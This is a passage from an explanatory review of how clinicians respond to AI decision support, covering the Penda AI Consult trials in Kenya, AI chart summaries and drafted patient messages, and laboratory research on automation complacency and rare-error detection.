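The improvement was also uneven. Clinicians who were already among the most responsive cut the share of visits they left in red from about 20% to almost none. Those with the highest rates improved and then slipped back despite continued coaching. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. The study lasted only 11 weeks, so it cannot show whether others would have slipped back later. In the Seoul hospital where doctors gradually overrode more drug alerts, the rise began only around month 12.

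The number of alerts gives some reason to expect fatigue. At the start, in about 45% of visits with the tool, the model's first check of some part of the notes produced a red response. In the Vanderbilt suicide-screening trial, by contrast, a pop-up appeared at about one visit in 27. In survey comments, some Penda clinicians complained of alert fatigue and of advice that kept changing. One said the tool still flagged injections after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

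However, the share of visits that started red fell to 35% with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the model flagged them, which would reduce interruptions. They may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned to write notes that trigger fewer alerts. In either case, they might not keep the habit if Penda removed the tool, and heavy reliance on AI could also weaken their skills.

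### What the colours are worth

A falling left-in-red rate is good news only if the red alerts are right, because the measure treats every refusal as a failure. To check the alerts, Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour with the doctors' ratings, using visits from both groups:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in testing |
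|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours clearly help separate good visits from bad ones for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. The doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red for treatment, so some clinicians may have been right to leave the alert unresolved. Ranking clinicians by this measure rewards them for clearing the model's alerts, whether or not the alerts are correct.

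Ignoring an alert can also be dangerous. Penda's staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group. In three of these cases, the tool gave advice that could have prevented or reduced the harm. One was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after the model repeatedly recommended checking the baby's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early in the study, when red alerts were unreliable, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendations. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer option, and one of these involved a drug that should not be used in early pregnancy. In the comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode and clinicians could not see its alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after it had generated several red alerts.

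### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of its authors began a trial to test whether AI Consult helps patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the tool (52 officers) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

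The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported problems without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08.

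The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, where his colleague Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients recover without much treatment. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult before the trial and remembered what they had learned, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

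The tool again improved the notes. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Specific actions changed much less. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the reviewed patients with a fever with the tool and 79% without it. The tool did not make them more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, but the results suggest that better notes do not necessarily mean better care.

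### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The adjusted result favours the tool, but more patients in the tool's group had treatment failures. Michigan Public reports the odds ratio as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could lead readers to think that fewer patients in that group had them.

The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomized officers instead of patients, and the officers worked at different clinics and saw different numbers of people. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics can have more failures even if the tool helps.

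An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but total failures are higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it go to clinic A. An adjusted analysis shows the benefit because it compares patients within each clinic. The trial's model also allowed for differences between officers. There were fewer than 200 failures in total, so a few officers whose patients often returned could have shifted the raw count.

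Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so this explanation is an inference from the uneven numbers. They report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker support than it seems. The adjusted figure is still the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

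### Good advice that officers did not follow

The trial also looked at what officers did after a red alert. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these and rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or about 92% in total. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A figure in the paper by Agweyu and colleagues shows how the response varied with the quality of the advice:

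| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

The panel also judged that 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were not clinically justified. Officers had followed the advice only partly in 487 of these cases, not at all in 214, and fully in 15, so the panel's main objection was that they did too little of what the AI recommended.

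At Penda, reviewers thought most refusals were mistakes. In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, by contrast, only 7% of the drug alerts were relevant, and physicians were usually right to ignore them. Inaccurate alerts therefore can't be the main reason for the refusals at Penda. Nor can clinicians failing to see the alerts, since officers had to acknowledge each red pop-up and usually acted on part of it.

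One explanation is that advice can be safe and appropriate without being very useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were rarely wrong. She also said her team may see five or six patients an hour. An officer with ten minutes for a patient might reasonably change the prescription and skip a suggested question about family history. The panel saw only the records, so it could not tell how busy the clinic was or what the patient had said. It also read the AI's advice before judging the officer, and a fluent recommendation may have made any other decision look worse than it was.

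The panel's verdict is still hard to dismiss completely. Even if only a quarter of the 701 cases of partial or no adherence were real mistakes, officers would have failed to act properly on about one red alert in six. This shows that clinicians can ignore good AI advice, but it is weaker evidence of alert fatigue as defined at the start. The trial did not report whether officers responded less over time, or whether those who received more alerts followed fewer of them. In the earlier study, the response to red alerts was poor at first and then improved.

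### Unsafe advice and green ticks

Officers followed unsafe advice fully or partly in 25 of 42 cases (60%), and safe advice in 712 of 918 (78%). They rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice, so they were not simply obeying the tool. But they followed both kinds in full at about the same rate. With only 42 cases of unsafe advice, the true rate at which they followed it in full could be between roughly 10% and 37%.

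Officers rejected 206 safe recommendations outright and at least partly followed 25 unsafe ones, so ignored advice was the more common problem. The two errors may not be equally harmful, since one wrong drug can do more damage than several missing details in a note. An officer who partly followed unsafe advice may have kept only the harmless part, though.

The 25 cases don't prove automation bias either, because the officers might have made the same decisions without the tool. The first version of AI Consult often supported mistakes that clinicians had already made, and some of the unsafe red alerts may have supported a mistake in one part of a plan while flagging another part. Reviewers could use shadow mode to check this, by finding unsafe advice that the model produced for both groups in the 2025 rollout and seeing whether clinicians who saw it were more likely to do what it recommended.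 Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice can test for automation bias more directly.

The trial's review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often clinicians missed problems because the tool raised no concern. For such problems, a green tick may be riskier than the silence of an ordinary alert system, since it shows the clinician that a check has taken place. In the earlier study, the doctors on the panel found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended in green for treatment. A clinician who took the tick as proof of a good plan would often have been wrong, at least by the panel's strict standard. Korom and colleagues combined visits with and without the tool in this analysis, so the 34% figure does not show whether seeing the tick made clinicians less careful. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors overall, so any harm from false reassurance was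 probably smaller than the benefit of the alerts.

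## AI summaries and draft messages that do not interrupt

Clinicians at Penda had to acknowledge a red alert before they could continue. Many health systems now also use LLMs to write text that requires no response, such as a summary of a patient's chart before a visit or a draft reply to a patient's message. The software produces this text for almost every patient, and there are no overrides to count.

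AI summaries and draft messages that do not interrupt should be less tiring than pop-ups, but clinicians can still overlook useful information or accept errors. In a trial at UCLA, clinicians ignored most of the summaries. In a simulation with draft messages, most doctors left mistakes uncorrected.

### The UCLA trial of chart summaries

In early 2026, Chin, Zhu and colleagues tested Epic's chart summaries in a 90-day randomized trial. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists 284 outpatient clinicians, half given the tool and half working as usual. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), the software selects a patient's recent notes, up to 30 notes or 24,000 characters (about 4,000 words), and writes a short summary. Clinicians can also choose the notes themselves.

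Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software generated. This share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third, while the share of clinicians who used the tool at least once in a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%. The average clinician received about 520 summaries and used about 74, or roughly one per working day.

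The clinicians still reported benefits. Their task load scores, which rate the effort of preparing for visits, fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale. Burnout scores fell by 0.20 points, and work exhaustion by 0.24 points on a four-point scale. But the tool saved only 1.2 seconds of charting time per visit.

Using the tool for one patient in seven could make preparation feel easier if those patients have the most confusing charts. However, the clinicians knew which group they were in, and those with the tool may have rated their work as easier because they expected it to be. Expectations are less likely to affect the logged times, which barely changed. The outcomes in UCLA's registration cover effort, time, burnout, usability and patients' experience, but not errors, so the trial could not show whether clinicians who read a summary missed more or less than those who did not.

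### Fatigue, distrust or sensible selection

Two-thirds of the clinicians were still using the tool in the third month, although more of them would advise colleagues against it than would recommend it. Yesil Science exaggerates when it writes that they "hated" the tool and abandoned it "in droves".

Use seems to have fallen early and then levelled off. If the software produced a similar number of summaries each month, an average of 14.2% implies that clinicians used about 11% in the second month, so nearly all of the fall would have come between the first month and the second. Growing fatigue would probably have kept lowering use. An early drop fits better with clinicians trying a new tool on many patients and then continuing to use it for the few it helped. UCLA also held weekly question sessions in the first three weeks, which may have raised early use.

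Doctors can have good reasons not to open a summary. A doctor who saw a patient last month gains little from a summary of notes that she wrote herself. Nobody judged which of the 74,474 summaries were worth opening, so use may have fallen without doctors opening fewer of the useful ones. Physicians in the same health system used the depression display much more often, but it appeared only when they had a reason to look.

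Distrust probably played a part too. Among the clinicians who had the tool, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. But some of them may have thought the summaries were accurate and objected only to limitations such as the 30-note limit.

UCLA could use its logs to distinguish between these explanations. If clinicians were being selective, use should have fallen mainly for patients they already knew and stayed steady for new patients with long charts. Fatigue should have reduced use for both groups, especially among clinicians who received the most summaries. Clinicians who distrusted the tool might have stopped using it soon after finding an error, or kept opening summaries but spent longer checking the notes. Based on the published figures, the best explanation for most of the fall seems to be that clinicians tried the tool out and then used it selectively.

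### What summaries leave out

Clinicians who distrust these summaries have some reason to. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed comments by ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, on 147 summaries from an earlier version of Epic's tool. The comments included 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints of missing information, and only five reports of hallucinations or other false statements. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. Another described a severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

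This version used a GPT-4 model from March 2023, which could take in so little text that one physician could fit in only two notes. Newer models can take in far more, but Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of Epic's hospital summaries at a seven-hospital system in which the software used an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes. Notes often repeat each other, so the summaries didn't necessarily leave out 94% of what mattered. But a clinician reading a fluent summary can't easily tell what was in the other notes.

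The same evaluation used an AI detector to compare each statement in 671 summaries with the record. It flagged 11.79% of the statements, or about seven of the roughly 60 in a typical summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 97% of statements in a test of only five summaries. The flagged share does not show how many errors would have affected a patient's care.

Physicians in San Diego reported far fewer false statements than the detector flagged. The two studies covered different versions of the software, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, physicians who comment on a summary probably do not check all 60 statements against the chart, so they likely leave some errors unreported.

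### Drafts of discharge summaries

A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the patient's other doctors. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received draft summaries by email every morning. The physicians used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

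The physicians also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One draft mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment was complete and that the tablets were to prevent a different infection. A physician thought this omission could cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers decided it posed no risk.

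These figures show that physicians can find errors when asked to look, but not how many errors they missed, because an unnoticed omission would not appear in the feedback.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York came closer to measuring missed errors. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, from Becker's, reports that across 100 admissions, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the text in AI-written summaries than in physician-written ones. Senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. They also rated these summaries as more complete, and a summary with more statements has more chances to be wrong. But the extra errors should have led to more editing, which suggests that the junior doctors checked the AI's drafts too lightly.

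### Draft messages with planted errors

Many patients can write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of these messages rose by 157% during the Covid-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Some health systems therefore have an LLM draft a reply, which the clinician can edit, send or discard. The main risk is that the clinician sends a draft that contains a mistake.

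Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this risk in a simulation published in 2025. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained factual mistakes or omissions that could harm a patient.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error properly. Only one doctor caught all four, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental effort.

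Seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, so these figures also imply that roughly six others, or about half of those who edited the draft, left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how well its clinicians check drafts.

The study was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. It also had no group that wrote replies without AI. Some doctors in such a group would have made mistakes too, particularly by leaving something out, so the simulation shows that doctors miss errors in drafts but not that drafts make replies worse overall. Experiments that give doctors wrong diagnostic advice can measure the advice's effect if they include a group that works without AI.

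### How much editing a draft needs

Researchers at Dartmouth College studied how far AI drafts differ from the replies clinicians would have written. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested drafts on 700 messages, outside live use. Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but the researchers used most of these to train models.

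They scored each draft by how much of it matched a clinician's own reply. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The score combines the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's own reply would have five, and two sentences match. Precision is 20%, recall is 40% and the score is 27%. The best commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, did about this well, with a score of 26%. (Newer models may do better.)

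Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 26% reduction in editing. The reduction is relative to editing a useless draft, not to writing without AI. In the example, the clinician must delete eight sentences and write three, which makes 11 changes. With a useless draft, the clinician would have to delete ten and write five, which makes 15 changes, so the better draft requires 27% fewer. With no draft at all, the clinician would simply write five sentences. The draft therefore saves time only if deleting eight sentences is quicker than writing the two that the clinician keeps from it.

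A good draft can also get a low score. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 24%. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that even a good colleague's reply would need heavy editing.

The missing questions are more worrying than the differences in wording. The table shows how often replies contained each of four kinds of content. The AI figures are averages for three small models given no extra instructions or training.

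| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models tended to answer where a clinician would first have asked for more information. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft contains no false statement for a hurried doctor to notice, but sending it could delay the right diagnosis. Further training on what clinicians thought a good reply should contain raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29%, so this weakness is at least partly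 fixable.

Studies of drafts in real use have found modest or mixed effects on time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message. At Columbia University Irving Medical Center, replies were 29.5% faster when clinicians used a draft, but average response time rose by 8.6% after the center introduced the tool, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Clinicians probably used drafts mainly for simple messages they would have answered quickly anyway. They may also have lost time reading drafts they then discarded.

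### Why the same kind of tool is ignored and trusted too much

Clinicians decide whether to use AI text and, separately, how carefully to check it, so a doctor who opens one summary in seven may still believe everything in the summaries they open. The UCLA figures concern use, and the Biro simulation concerns checking.

Ignoring an AI summary and trusting it completely both take less effort than checking it against all the notes. Suppose a patient's notes take five minutes to read and the summary takes 30 seconds. A clinician who ignores the summary spends five minutes, one who trusts it completely spends 30 seconds, and one who reads it and then checks it against all the notes spends five and a half minutes. Busy clinicians have good reason to avoid the full check, so they may ignore the summary, trust it or check only the parts that look odd.

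There is little sign that UCLA's clinicians often read summaries instead of the notes. Even if the 1.2 seconds saved per visit came entirely from visits where they used a summary, they saved only about eight seconds in each of those visits. Most clinicians presumably kept reading the chart, although they could have spent less time on the notes and more on other parts of the record.

Clinicians are also most likely to want a summary when the chart is long and they do not know the patient. April Liang, a Stanford physician who took part in the research, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft included a patient's anaemia, which mattered for later care. But a doctor who has just met a patient can't check a summary from memory, and software limited to 30 notes covers a smaller share of a long chart than of a short one. Clinicians could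 therefore use summaries rarely overall but rely heavily on the ones that are hardest to check.

A clinician who does nothing with a chart summary can still read the notes, but a draft message is ready to send, so accepting it is the easiest way to finish the task. This may be one reason doctors in the simulation let so many errors through, and it suggests that hospitals should worry more about overreliance on drafts than on summaries. Today's Hospitalist quotes Timothy Burdick, one of the Dartmouth researchers, as saying that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time on it than on writing a new one. That doctor can discard the draft and start again, but it is quicker to send it with a few light changes.

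NYU Langone has since tried to make its AI summaries easier to check by linking every fact to the original note. This should help clinicians catch false statements, because they can verify a doubtful one in seconds instead of searching the chart. The links cannot help much with omissions, the most common error at both San Diego and Stanford, because a missing fact has no link.

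## Laboratory studies of monitoring automation that is usually right

Most of the doctors in the Baltimore–Washington simulation let errors in AI drafts through, but the simulation could not show whether they would have read worse drafts more carefully. Psychologists have studied this question for more than thirty years, often with flight simulators. Their experiments suggest that people check an automated system less when it rarely fails, at least when they are busy with something else. Even so, fewer errors in total may get past them with a more reliable system.

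### Complacency in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

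For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

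This experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, although it is often cited as evidence that people stop checking accurate systems. Some participants in the constant group had automation that was consistently unreliable. The result suggests that people check less once a system's behaviour becomes predictable and other work competes for their attention. A ward doctor with many other tasks is in much the same position.

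Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested how the reliability of automation affects monitoring. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. The more reliable the automation was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Their monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability. It also got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays took more mental effort to check.

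The second of their two experiments included a single automation failure over three sessions. This is closer to real aviation than a simulator that fails every few minutes, but one failure per person is little evidence of how often that person would catch others. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it less well. Their trust may have led them to look away, or they may have kept their trust because they overlooked failures.

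An eye-tracking experiment with three automated displays gave less clear results. Participants caught about the same share of failures at each level of reliability. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when workload was higher.

### False alarms, misses and what people do in silence

In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois.

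Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In 40 of 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. For a third group, the alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the fourth, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

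| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | How often students accepted the alarm's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | – |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 35% |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 5% |

The students whose alarm missed most failures caught nearly all of them by watching the gauge. They steered worse, but they responded to the alarm as fast as the group with the perfect alarm. The misses therefore reduced their reliance on the alarm but not their compliance with it, as the theory predicts.

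False alarms hurt performance more. Students who got false alarms reported failures more slowly and less accurately than students with no alarm. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

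The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and both faulty alarms were wrong in 40% of trials. If clinicians react in the same way, though, frequent false alerts may have the benefit of keeping them looking at the patient's data themselves. Removing most of the false alerts would free clinicians' attention, but they might also stop looking for what the system misses.

### The low-prevalence effect

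Research on visual search gives another reason to expect people to miss rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images similar to those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's team proposed that each time people correctly decide an image contains no tool, they become likely to give up a little sooner on the next one.

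Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is a failure to see. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer:

| Images containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
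| 2% | 31% | 10% |

In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". Even those who could not correct their answers slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had made one. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity does not raise the error rate when people can correct themselves. This may go too far, since misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a group of only ten people could easily have been too small to confirm a real increase.

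They also doubt that the effect applies to radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and has little reason to press a key by reflex. They cite a radiology experiment in which prevalence did not significantly affect accuracy. Later studies found otherwise. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and US airport screeners are both susceptible to the effect.

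People may miss rare targets largely because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. In most analyses, rarity explained little once mind wandering was taken into account. However, the study did not control when people's minds wandered, so a third factor, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

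The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also led people to report more targets that were not there.

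### Why rare AI errors may behave like rare targets

A clinician who checks an AI's output is searching for its mistakes. Half of the recommendations contain a mistake if the AI is right half the time, but only one in a hundred does if it is right 99% of the time. An improvement in accuracy can therefore move the clinician from the easier condition in Wolfe's experiment, where targets were common, to the harder one, where they were rare.

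Even without AI, people who read screening images are looking for something rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that one particular marker of possible cancer, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, is rarer still, appearing in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. AI errors also come in many kinds, so an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases may make any particular kind of mistake only once in several thousand cases.

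AI errors could be harder to catch than rare tools in a search experiment. People in the experiments know they are looking for a tool or a T, while a clinician may not know what an AI error will look like. They must also look at each image to give an answer, whereas a clinician can accept an AI's answer without looking at anything else. But clinicians may know the patient and notice that something does not fit.

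If the comparison holds, a hospital could try a remedy from the same research by occasionally showing clinicians a known AI error and telling them whether they caught it. In the 2026 experiments with probe trials, people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in known targets and gave feedback on them. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target people had practised on, so planting errors in drug doses might do little to help clinicians notice a missing diagnosis.

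### How far the laboratory results apply

Many of these participants were students or young adults with no patients to protect, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Parasuraman co-wrote, finds complacency in experts as well as novices. It also concludes that simple practice does not eliminate complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

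The experiments were also short. Fleck and Mitroff's took about 80 minutes, while a clinician may use the same software for years. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse with experience, so short sessions may understate the problem. But clinicians see what happens to some of their patients, and may learn from this which AI recommendations need a closer look.

It is often sensible to check a reliable system less. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the error if there is one. With an AI that is 90% accurate, a clinician spends an average of 20 minutes checking for each error found. At 98% accuracy, this rises to 100 minutes, which is still worthwhile if the error might be a 39-fold overdose, but not if it is an awkward phrase in a letter. A rising miss rate therefore does not prove that people are checking too little. To show that, researchers would have to establish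 how much checking was worthwhile.

Most of Bailey and Scerbo's results fit this explanation, since people learn with experience that failures are rare, and a more complex display takes more effort to check. Other findings fit less well. People don't choose to press the wrong key or lose attention during a search. Dixon's students also made the opposite mistake, spending effort on checks when they could have trusted the alarm's silence.

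### Accuracy against vigilance

What matters to patients is how many errors get through, which depends on both the AI's accuracy and the share of its errors that clinicians miss:

errors that get through = recommendations × (1 − accuracy) × share of errors missed

The table applies this to 100 recommendations, with invented figures:

| AI accuracy | Errors made by the AI | Share the clinician misses | Errors that get through |
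|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 95% | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| 98% | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |

The clinician is much less vigilant with either of the better systems. This drop in vigilance outweighs the gain in accuracy with the 95% system, leaving patients worse off, but not with the 98% system.

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, so fewer get through only if the share missed less than doubles, which here means staying below 60%. Raising it from 90% to 98% helps whatever the clinician does, because even someone who never checked anything would let through only two errors in 100, compared with three before. Complacency can therefore cancel a small gain in accuracy but not a large enough one.

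The visual search results suggest that a reversal is not the usual outcome. People would miss about 35 of the 500 tools in 1,000 of Wolfe's images with frequent targets, and about three of the ten tools in 1,000 images with rare targets. The miss rate quadrupled, but total misses fell by more than 90% because there were far fewer tools. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, a fivefold drop in targets, from 10% to 2%, raised the miss rate only from 19% to 31%.

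These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. If a better AI mainly eliminates obvious mistakes that clinicians would have caught anyway, the remaining errors will be the hardest to notice. Clinicians would then miss a larger share of them even if they checked as carefully as before, and the improvement would prevent fewer errors than the AI's accuracy suggests.

### Experiments that vary an AI's error rate

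Several recent experiments have varied how accurate an AI is, or appears to be, and measured how much people use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and won 50 cents each time it succeeded.

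Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only six cents while the tool's value fell by 20. People may have bid cautiously because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, but that does not explain why the failure rate made so little difference. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams also mattered little, which suggests that people do not become much warier after a foolish-looking mistake than after an understandable one.

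*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) draws on three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople used a model to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. In one experiment, participants agreed with the model about 75% of the time when the researchers said it was 60% accurate, and 82% when they said it was 95% accurate. Across all three, agreement rose by about two percentage points for every ten-point increase in accuracy.

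Tajima used these results to simulate nurses' decisions. The formula is much like the one above, but uses reliance in place of the share of errors missed. For inexperienced nurses on complex tasks, the model predicts 41 errors per 100 decisions with an AI that is 50% accurate, 26 at 70% and about nine at 90%. Errors fall as accuracy rises because reliance rises so slowly. But agreement is a poor measure of how carefully people check, since someone who checks every prediction will also agree with the correct ones. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and complexity, so hospitals should not use the exact numbers to choose a system.

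A second version of the simulation allows for nurses' own mistakes when they overrule the AI:

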